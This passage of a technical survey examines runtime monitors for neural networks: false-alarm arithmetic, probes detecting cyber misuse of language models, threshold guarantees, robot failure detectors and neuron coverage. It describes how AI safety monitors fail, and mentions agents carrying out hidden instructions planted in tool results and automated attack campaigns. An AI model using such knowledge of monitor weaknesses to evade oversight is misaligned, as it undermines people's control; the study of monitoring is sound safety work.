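| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

Under the strongest noise, the activation monitor rejected 46% of the images that the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong, so an alarm was a sign that the network was probably correct. This is probably because the monitor can't raise an alarm when the network fails to detect the runway at all.

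The image monitor, by contrast, rejected every noisy image. In thick fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such degradation is rare. Fog is also outside the detector's stated conditions, which require clear daylight, but the ODD monitor had no information about the weather.

They conclude that monitors of all three kinds still leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. They don't say how much availability an aircraft would need, and they scored each image separately, so we don't know how many landings false alarms would interrupt. But the first test alone supports their conclusion, because a pilot couldn't make much use of a system that discards 31% of its images when the answer is correct.

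### From a rate to a number of alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can mean frequent false alarms when a monitor checks many images. At one setting, the monitor of digit patterns falsely flagged only 0.4% of images. At the same rate, a monitor checking a camera's 30 frames a second would raise 432 false alarms an hour, or about one every eight seconds.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row before warning the driver. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, three in a row would have a probability of 0.004³, and the driver would get a false warning about once every 145 hours. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one frame usually causes another in the next. If the false alarms came in bursts of ten frames, there would be about 43 bursts an hour, and the three-frame rule wouldn't remove any of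 them.

Waiting several frames before raising an alarm also leaves less time to react. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) analyses a car whose tracking software loses a stopped vehicle ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and which crashes after five more. At ten frames a second, the crash comes 1.4 seconds after the detections start to fail, and a three-frame rule would use 0.3 seconds of that time.

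For language models, the greater difficulty is usually that misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each alarm, the false ones take about 500 hours.

The share of alarms that are true, or precision, depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the share of cases that are harmful, π:

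precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Half the alarms are true when πd = (1 − π)f, which gives f = πd / (1 − π). In the example, f is 0.0001 × 0.8 / 0.9999, or about 0.008%.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Catching more of the harmful conversations does little to raise the share of alarms that are true. Even a monitor that caught all 100 would need a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% for half its alarms to be true.

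This is also why the runway figures can't be applied directly elsewhere. The activation monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8.3%, and 38% of its alarms were correct because the network failed on one in five images. If harm occurred in only one case out of 10,000, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in 4,200 would be correct.

Monitors for vehicles also raise many false alarms when only dangerous errors count. Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors. Four used operating conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast rather than activations, and the fifth raised alarms at random. When the researchers counted every missed object as an error, none of the four caught as many errors as the random one. They then counted only missed objects that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, which occurred in roughly 0.5% of the images. By this measure, four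 of the five monitors, including the random one, raised false alarms on between 39% and 77% of all images.

The exception was Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which needlessly rejected only 3.2%. Its safety gain was zero, although they count the low rate as a success. It caught no more dangerous errors than a monitor that never raises an alarm, which would have rejected nothing needlessly.

### False alarms over many steps

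An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and each step gives the monitor another chance to be wrong. If the false-alarm rate per step is p and the steps are independent, a harmless task of n steps gets through without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
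| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks with 100 steps, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.05% per step.

In practice, the steps in a task are rarely independent. Suppose all the false alarms occur in one tenth of the tasks, perhaps those that involve network security, and half of the steps in those tasks set off an alarm. The rate per step is still 5%, but only about 10% of ten-step tasks now have a false alarm, instead of the 40% expected if steps were independent. Each affected task has five false alarms on average. With any correlation, the share of ten-step tasks with a false alarm lies between 5%, when either all the steps in a task set off an alarm or none do, and 50%, when no task has more than one.

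Correlation between false alarms thus lowers the share of tasks that have one, but it concentrates the alarms on a few users, who can hardly work, while most users never see one. Developers also can't derive the rate per task from the rate per step. They have to measure it on whole tasks, just as the researchers had to count whole drives to learn the car's availability.

The false-alarm rate on long prompts can depend heavily on the monitor's design. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes they built for Gemini on ordinary coding requests and on similar requests padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One MultiMax probe, which uses the highest-scoring token in each of its 20 heads, had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on the short prompts and 82% on the long ones. By the formula above, 82% is the rate expected if each long prompt were equivalent to 153 independent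 short ones. Another probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum, had rates of 0.7% on the short prompts and 1.2% on the long ones, making each long prompt equivalent to fewer than two short ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar remedy: during training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray token can't cause a conversation to be flagged. In operation, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number.

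The training also gives the most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes in harmless conversations. This suits a monitor that can cut off a reply at any token. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, with each probe set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and together they reduced it the most.

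### A monitor for cyber misuse

The monitor of Alfano and colleagues, the Iris Cyber Probe, is a detailed test of how far a probe can go without a second classifier to check its alarms. Its developer, Reflection AI, built it for its own language model, Beam. For each token, the monitor takes 5,120 activations from one layer and reduces them to 64 features. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers with a minGRU, a simple recurrent network:

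hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ

Here hₜ is the memory after token t, and cₜ is the candidate new content for that token. The gate zₜ, a number between 0 and 1 for each memory entry, determines how much of the old content to replace. This resembles the exponential moving average, except that the monitor learns how much old content to keep at each token. The score can stay high over the tokens that follow a harmful request and fall again after a refusal.

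The training data were 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens. About half came from real deployments and a third from an automated campaign, in which a language model tried to get an agent to carry out a given attack. The attacking model could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, or alter the agent's tool results. The rest came from two outside suppliers, Gray Swan and Handshake. Probes trained only on the campaign's conversations did well on new conversations from the campaign but much worse on those from deployments and suppliers.

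The researchers set the thresholds on whole transcripts, so that at most 1% or 5% of the harmless ones in the validation data would have any alarm. They made this choice because one false alarm can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. The table compares the monitor with Kimi K3, a large language model that judged one passage at a time together with the preceding conversation:

| Monitor and setting | Harmful passages detected | Harmful transcripts detected | Harmless transcripts flagged |
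|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe, 1% | 65.0% | 80.2% | 0.98% |
| Kimi K3, 1% | 27.7% | 64.9% | 1.22% |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 5% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Kimi K3, 5% | 72.7% | 92.6% | 5.85% |

At the 5% setting, the probe leads by 20 points on passages but by less than two on transcripts. The passage figure matters to a developer who wants to block only the harmful part of a session, and the transcript figure to one who suspends the session at the first alarm. At the 1% setting, the probe leads clearly on both measures but misses a third of the harmful passages. In 279 of the 2,660 harmful transcripts that the probe flagged at the 5% setting, the first alarm was incorrect because it came before any passage labeled harmful.

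The results also show correlation at work. Within harmless transcripts, the monitor flagged 0.80% of the passages. The published figures imply about 13 passages per harmless transcript, so independent alarms would have affected about 10% of these transcripts. The actual share was 5.4%, with about two flagged passages in each. (Part of the difference arises because some transcripts are much longer than others.)

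In transcripts that did contain harm, the monitor flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless. The researchers read some of these passages and found that many seemed harmful, so the labelling model had probably missed them. They did not change the labels or the scores. False-alarm rates for language models always depend on such judgements, whereas anyone can check where a runway is in an image.

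In a set of recordings, Gray Swan's attacking agent made 15,507 attempts against Beam, of which 1,282 succeeded. At the 5% setting, the monitor flagged all but 87 of the successful attacks by the end of the answer. The agent hadn't had to evade the monitor, so this doesn't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who was trying to evade it.

Probes still require little computation in deployment, with some qualifications. With 64 simultaneous users, running the monitor on a fifth graphics processor, separate from the four that ran Beam, slowed output by 0.6% but reduced output per processor by about a fifth. When the monitor shared one of the four, output slowed by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

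### Who gets the false alarms

With the thresholds fixed, the monitor's false-alarm rate varied greatly with the kind of work. The table gives the share of harmless sessions or transcripts that it flagged:

| Source | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Automated campaign | 0.21% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Handshake's cybersecurity conversations | 3.6% | 9.6% |
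| Gray Swan's agent transcripts | 1.8% | 19.3% |

The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the results show clearly enough that the monitor interrupts harmless work more often when that work is closer to cybersecurity. A single false alarm rate is therefore of little use without a description of the traffic.

The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also raised more false alarms on harmless discussions of security than on ordinary coding prompts. It flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations that discussed security over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text instead of activations, flagged even more, with 14.1% of the same questions and 19.7% of the same conversations.

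The researchers accepted this deliberately when they set the threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question. This makes sense for a service where ordinary requests vastly outnumber security questions, but it leaves security professionals with most of the false alarms. A runway detector has no comparable group of users, though its false alarms may also be more common at certain airports or in certain light.

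The best figures from live traffic come from Anthropic. For a month starting in December 2025, the company ran the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act on them. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic, so refusing everything it flagged would have blocked far too many requests. A second classifier examined the flagged exchanges, and the combined system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused would have been lower.

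An earlier paper had reported 0.38% for the first generation of these classifiers, but the probe isn't the reason for the difference, because a similar system without a probe refused 0.036% in the newer paper's comparison. The probe mainly cut the computation needed, by a factor of eight.

Whether a false alarm rate of 0.05% is low depends on what the monitor checks. For a chatbot, it means wrongly refusing one request in 2,000, which most users would hardly notice. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, most of the refusals are still mistakes. For a camera at 30 frames a second, the same rate would produce 54 false alarms an hour.

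Rates this low are also hard to confirm. One of the text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested raised no alarms on the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still reaches 0.12%. In the example of a million conversations, the rate would have to be a fifteenth of that for half the alarms to be true.

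## Can a false-alarm rate be guaranteed in advance?

A false-alarm rate measured on past cases doesn't by itself show what the rate will be in use, so researchers offer two kinds of guarantee. A geometric guarantee is based on calculating how far activations can move when an input changes slightly, and it covers every input close enough to the training data. A statistical guarantee uses harmless cases kept out of training to bound how often the monitor will raise false alarms on further cases of the same kind.

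### Accepting everything close to the training data

Cheng (2020) developed a geometric guarantee in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* after trying activation monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. Small changes in lighting during the day could produce activations missing from the record, so the monitor raised alarms when nothing unusual had happened. Loosening the monitor with validation images didn't solve the problem.

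Cheng's monitor therefore records a range for each neuron instead of a single value. The range covers every activation the neuron could have if the training image changed a little. Take a neuron with weights 3 and −1 that receives the numbers 2 and 4 from a training image, so that its activation is 2. Suppose each incoming number may change by up to Δ (delta) = 0.1. The activation is lowest when the first number falls and the second rises, and highest when they move the other way:

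lowest: 3×1.9 − 4.1 = 1.6

highest: 3×2.1 − 3.9 = 2.4

A box monitor built from this image accepts any value from 1.6 to 2.4. A pattern monitor records a 1, because the neuron is on throughout that range. With Δ = 0.6, the sum could be anywhere from −0.4 to 4.4, so the neuron could be on or off, and the pattern monitor would accept either a 0 or a 1.

Each layer's ranges are used to compute the next layer's, up to the monitored layer. This method, interval bound propagation, treats the ranges as independent. If two neurons always have the same activation, somewhere between 1.6 and 2.4, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8. The computed ranges are never too narrow, so the guarantee holds, but they can be too wide, which makes the monitor accept more activations than it has to.

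The monitor is guaranteed to raise no alarm on any input whose every value is within Δ of the corresponding value for some training input. The designer can apply this condition to the pixels or to the activations of an earlier layer. The proof gives no false-alarm rate because it doesn't show how many ordinary images meet the condition. Moving the camera slightly can change many pixels by far more than a small Δ. The verdict on a new image can also be unstable, since a tiny change to an image at the edge of the accepted region can set off an alarm. The proof doesn't establish that the network's answer is right, either. If a change within this limit makes the network fail, the monitor is certain to miss the failure.

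On the race track, the best ordinary monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.62%. The robust version reduced this to 0.125% and detected staged hazards such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. These rates were measured rather than derived from the proof. Cheng also found monitors that raised no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning. Increasing Δ widens every accepted range, so a designer can always remove false alarms by setting Δ so high that the monitor no longer detects hazards.

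### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A statistical guarantee doesn't depend on how the monitor works. Suppose a developer has a calibration set of m harmless cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. None of these cases would set off the alarm, but the true false-alarm rate is still above zero, because some future harmless case will probably score higher.

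Let α be the highest false-alarm rate the developer will accept. The true rate exceeds α only if all m calibration cases happened to miss the highest-scoring share α of harmless cases. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The developer also chooses δ, the acceptable risk of ending up with such a threshold, and needs

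(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a false-alarm rate of 5% at 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 harmless cases. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. In general, 95% confidence requires about 3/α cases. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor might need a false-alarm rate of 0.008% for half its alarms to be true. Confirming that rate would require about 37,000 harmless conversations with no alarms.

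Each case has to be a separate instance of whatever an alarm would stop. If an alarm stops an agent's whole task, the developer needs 59 separate tasks. Using 59 steps from one task doesn't work, because the steps resemble one another and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps.

With more cases, the threshold can be lower than the highest score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the lowest threshold for which the guarantee still holds. With 100 harmless calibration cases and a limit of 5%, that is the second-highest score. If a developer instead chose the threshold that flags 5% of those cases, the true false-alarm rate would have a 62% chance of exceeding 5%.

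### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a similar argument about ranks. Suppose a developer has n harmless calibration scores, and a new harmless case arrives. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe the resulting rule. The threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, where

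k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 cases and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score. A new harmless case exceeds it with probability at most 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 cases, k would be larger than n, so the method sets an infinite threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence | Harmless cases needed for conformal prediction |
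|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

Conformal prediction needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Any particular set of 19 cases has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of giving a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%. An operator who installs one monitor with one threshold may prefer the stricter guarantee.

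Both methods assume that the cases encountered in deployment resemble the calibration cases. Neither method can test this assumption, because neither uses information about those later cases. Both guarantees also cover only false alarms, so a monitor that raised alarms at random on 4% of cases would satisfy a 5% limit.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the threats

To choose a threshold that also catches errors, a developer would like examples of what will cause them, but those may not exist yet. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much such examples matter. They exposed 24 monitors for image classifiers, including box monitors and Mahalanobis distances, to nine threats each. The threats were new classes, distorted images and adversarial attacks, the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used. They tuned each threshold on four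 sets of data. One contained only ordinary images, and the others added images from the threat being tested, from the eight other threats, or from all nine.

A good threshold had to balance the errors caught against the correct answers accepted. The researchers first measured this balance with the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 trials the chosen threshold rejected every image. This can happen when the tuning data contain many errors. If the network misclassifies two thirds of the images, rejecting everything gives a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 67%, and so an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1. They then tried rebalancing the data. They also replaced F1 with the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted, which is zero if the monitor rejects everything.

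Thresholds worked best when tuned on the threat the monitor would later face. Tuning on all nine threats was not measurably better than leaving that one out, probably because the other eight diluted it. When the threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone with the geometric mean worked at least as well as adding the other eight threats. Dang and colleagues examined one case to find out why. The added threats included very odd images that the network still classified correctly and almost invisible changes that made it fail, so the scores were much more spread out than those the monitor would later encounter.

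The study compares tuning data by rank, so it shows which data usually worked best but not by how much. Even the ordinary images needed correct labels, since the monitors had to catch the network's mistakes on them. Still, a developer who can't foresee the threats seems to lose little by using ordinary data alone, which is also all that a false-alarm guarantee requires. The study is also a reason to distrust published results for monitors tuned on the same threat they were tested on.

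### Thresholds for robots that follow instructions

Some robots now run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into movements. These models grew out of language models that can also process images, so a monitor that reads their activations belongs to both fields compared here.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the last-layer activations of such models, using labels that recorded only whether each attempt at a task had succeeded. Some earlier detectors treated any departure from successful attempts as a failure. The *SAFE* researchers considered this too strict for a general-purpose robot, which often meets unfamiliar tasks that it can still perform.

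The detector gives a failure score at every step, and the threshold changes over time. Suppose the scores of successful attempts average 0.1 at the start, 0.4 while the robot grasps an object and 0.2 afterwards. A threshold 0.2 above the average would be 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.4. A score of 0.5 would set off an alarm at the start but not during the grasp, whereas a constant threshold high enough for the grasp would miss that early warning. Conformal prediction determines how far above the average the threshold must be for the scores of a new successful attempt to stay below it from beginning to end with probability 1 − α. This guarantee already accounts for the way the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the steps.

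*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) adopts this kind of threshold, and *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes a related one in FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful attempts. Such thresholds suit tasks of similar length. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its tasks, such as one with a drawer, vary too much in duration for the step number to be meaningful.

A threshold that limits alarms to 5% of steps can still produce several alarms per attempt. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a linear probe that, within failed attempts, distinguished the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from attempts with unaltered images, and the monitor gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per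 attempt on those same attempts. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot had failed in 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images. Mahato and Ren call their threshold a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee.

Giving a robot a new task violates the assumption behind conformal prediction. Gu and colleagues calibrated a detector on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones in five combinations of model and setting. For the split of tasks they plotted, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the promised rate in two combinations and exceeded it in the other three. One of those three used a real robot arm, where the better version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks, compared with 0.87 on familiar ones.

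In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the calibration data more like actual use. They ran the robot again with distracting objects in the scene and reworded instructions. Using these attempts for calibration alone improved the separation of failures from successes in all four settings, and using them for training as well improved it further. However, the published measures don't show whether the false-alarm rate matched its target. The altered attempts are also only a guess at what the robot will encounter, so the formal guarantee doesn't extend to actual use.

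### Guaranteeing detection as well

Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both kinds of error. Their method looks for a threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early detection rate of at least β, where early means before the robot visibly fails:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

The method tests many candidate thresholds on the calibration data. A threshold passes only if one that violated either limit would be very unlikely to produce such good results. If none passes, the method sets no threshold, and the developer learns before installation that the monitor can't guarantee both limits.

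The researchers repeated the experiment 14 times with different tasks or data, using calibration sets of 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. The table compares the joint method with ordinary conformal prediction on the same monitor. The joint method's false-alarm rates are averages over the runs in which it found a threshold.

| Limit on false alarms | Runs in which the joint method found a threshold | Early detection promised | Joint method: false alarms on familiar / new tasks | Conformal prediction: false alarms on familiar / new tasks |
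|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | none | none | 9.3% / 15.6% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 35% | 10.4% / 15.5% | 19.2% / 37.2% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 45% | 15.2% / 24.5% | 28.6% / 56.9% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 65% | 31.1% / 59.2% | 46.1% / 79.2% |

On familiar tasks, conformal prediction kept the average false-alarm rate within the limit, although between 29% and 43% of individual runs exceeded it. The paper counts this against the method, but conformal prediction guarantees only the average. On new tasks, the guarantee failed, and the false-alarm rate was nearly twice the limit when the limit was set at 20% or 30%.

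The joint method did better on new tasks, partly because it is very cautious. With a limit of 20%, it produced 10.4% false alarms on familiar tasks, which left room for the increase on new ones. Its results also exclude the runs in which it found no threshold, and those may have been the harder ones. When the limit was 50%, even this method exceeded it on new tasks. A limit of 10% was unattainable with these calibration sets, and tests on a real robot had only 12 to 14 successes per run, too few to use the method.

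### An audit of probes for language models

Gao carried out a similar test for language models. The audit covers four benchmarks, each with its own target:

- High-stakes prompts: the monitor has to recognise inputs from the study by McKenzie and colleagues.
- Refusals: the monitor predicts, before the first word of the answer, whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.
- AgentDojo: an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result that contains a hidden instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
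- ST-WebAgentBench: the monitor predicts whether an agent that operates customer-management software in a browser will fail its task.

For each benchmark, Gao compared a monitor that used only the visible text, one that used activations, and one that used both. On all but the high-stakes prompts, the text monitor also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Gao used calibration cases to set thresholds that would keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then kept those thresholds fixed for the test.

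On AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any attempt that turned out safe, and as a detection if it flags any attempt in which the agent followed the hidden instruction. The same case can therefore count as both.

| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting | False alarms at 5% setting | Detected at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
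|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High-stakes prompts, activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| High-stakes prompts, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusals, activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
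| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, activations (last token) | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, activations (mean of all tokens) | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor that averaged activations over all tokens had the highest AUROC on AgentDojo, 0.92, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the hidden instruction. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over whole cases. The other three monitors had thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, but their actual rates were between 18.7% and 20.0%.

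Activations did help on the first two benchmarks. At the 5% setting, the combined monitor outperformed the text monitor, catching 26 percentage points more of the high-stakes prompts and 11 points more of the refusals. About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test were also in the training data, but the advantage remained when Gao left those out.

### Too little data, poor separation or shift

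A threshold can fail for different reasons, which need different fixes. On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had too little data, with only 23 harmless calibration cases. At 95% confidence, the formula requires 59 cases to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% and 29 to keep it below 10%. With 23, the lowest limit it can support is 12.2%. The procedure therefore set an infinite threshold, which never raises an alarm. Because this would count as a false-alarm rate of 0%, Gao instead reports that no threshold was possible.

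Having too few calibration cases also makes thresholds higher than necessary. The high-stakes benchmark had 69 harmless calibration cases, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them. On average, one new harmless case in 70, or 1.4%, exceeds such a threshold. The activation monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 1.0%, a fifth of what the developer had allowed. With more calibration cases, the threshold could have been lower and the monitor could have caught more.

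The refusal benchmark had ample calibration data (372 cases), and the activation monitor stayed within both false-alarm limits. But at the 5% limit it detected only 71.9% of refusals, and choosing the threshold without the 95% confidence requirement would have raised that only to 74.8%. Detection is limited because the scores of refused and answered requests overlap too much, and more calibration data can't reduce the overlap.

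Better training might improve a monitor at low false-alarm rates, but AUROC can be a poor guide to whether it has. When Gao trained a monitor specifically for false-alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% setting, however, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Applying the same idea to the 5% setting lowered detection to 57.4%.

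Results on AgentDojo show the effect of distribution shift. The 10% threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which new harmless cases should exceed about 5% of the time. The activation monitor that read the last token raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (19%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The agent, the attack and the threshold were unchanged, but the calibration and test sets contained different user tasks. A larger calibration set of the same kind would have made the threshold more precise, but it would not have corrected for the difference in tasks.

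The size of this excess depends on how many attempts each case includes. Gao repeated the analysis with fewer attempts per case, recalibrating each time. At the 10% setting, the text monitor and the combined monitor had false-alarm rates of 8.8% and 11.8% with one attempt, and 12.1% and 10.6% with five. The rates reached 20% only with all ten attempts. A guarantee on the average rate also doesn't ensure the same rate for every group of users. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the simulated Slack workplace, where its rate was 14.3% compared with 2.7% overall.

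The audit is too small to show how often activation monitors fail in general. The two models it names as sources of activations have three and seven billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems. AgentDojo contributed a single type of attack and 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. Gao had already seen earlier results on the benchmarks for high-stakes prompts and refusals. No monitor passed the audit's test for a valid alarm policy, but that test included a minimum detection rate of 80%, which Gao describes as a project rule, not a universal standard.

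## What do monitors miss when conditions change?

In Gao's audit, monitors exceeded their false-alarm limits on AgentDojo even though only the user tasks had changed. To anticipate such failures, an operator has to know the conditions in which developers tested a monitor. Researchers often call this coverage, but they use the word in four ways.

### Four meanings of coverage

| Meaning | Example | What a high value leaves open |
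|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that the monitor catches (the detection rate) | A monitor catches 80 of 100 wrong runway detections | Whether it does as well in other conditions |
| Share of the operational design domain (ODD) that the data represent | The test images include every combination of distance and time of day | Whether the monitor works in those conditions |
| Share of neurons that the test inputs activate | 900 of 1,000 neurons exceed a threshold at least once | Whether the tests found any mistakes |
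| Probability that a conformal range contains a new case | The scores of 95% of successful robot attempts stay below the threshold | Whether failures score any higher |

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge their tests by the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This says little about a neural network, because almost every input runs the same lines of code and the weights determine what happens. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t, it is

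NC(T, t) = (neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

The 10,000 test images of MNIST reached between 57.7% and 83.6% on three networks, so there seemed to be room for more thorough tests.

But the measure ignores combinations. In a layer of 40 neurons, two images reach full coverage if each activates the 20 neurons that the other leaves off, yet they produce only two of about a trillion on-off patterns. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only beyond that point. (The value depends on the threshold and the network, which may be why the MNIST figures were lower.)

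Researchers also tested whether higher coverage leads to better networks. An early paper's title states its main finding, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated another study with four datasets and nine networks. When the researchers retrained networks on generated test images, quality did not rise steadily with coverage. Images that increased coverage helped no more than images that left it unchanged.

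Yang and colleagues also found more mistakes with a search that calculates which pixel changes most increase the network's error than with a search guided by coverage. But retraining the network on the mistakes from the first search didn't fix those found by the coverage-guided search, so that search still had some value.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that coverage measures how fully the tests exercise what the network learned in training. If the training images contain no snow, a test set without snow can still reach high coverage.

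Later measures record more than whether a neuron turned on. One divides each neuron's range in the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that tests push outside that range, so the kind of input that a box monitor would flag raises the count. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also describes measures based on combinations of neurons, clusters of activations and paths through several layers.

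A prominent recent measure, NLC, adds up the absolute covariances between the neurons of each layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower it. If two inputs give a neuron the activations 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more inputs with 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by ignoring inputs that lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests, because starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5 and starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

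In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues applied several such measures to language models, including GPT-2 and a Llama model. Inputs that made a model fail increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so nearly all of the increase came from novelty. The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, which they did in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another.

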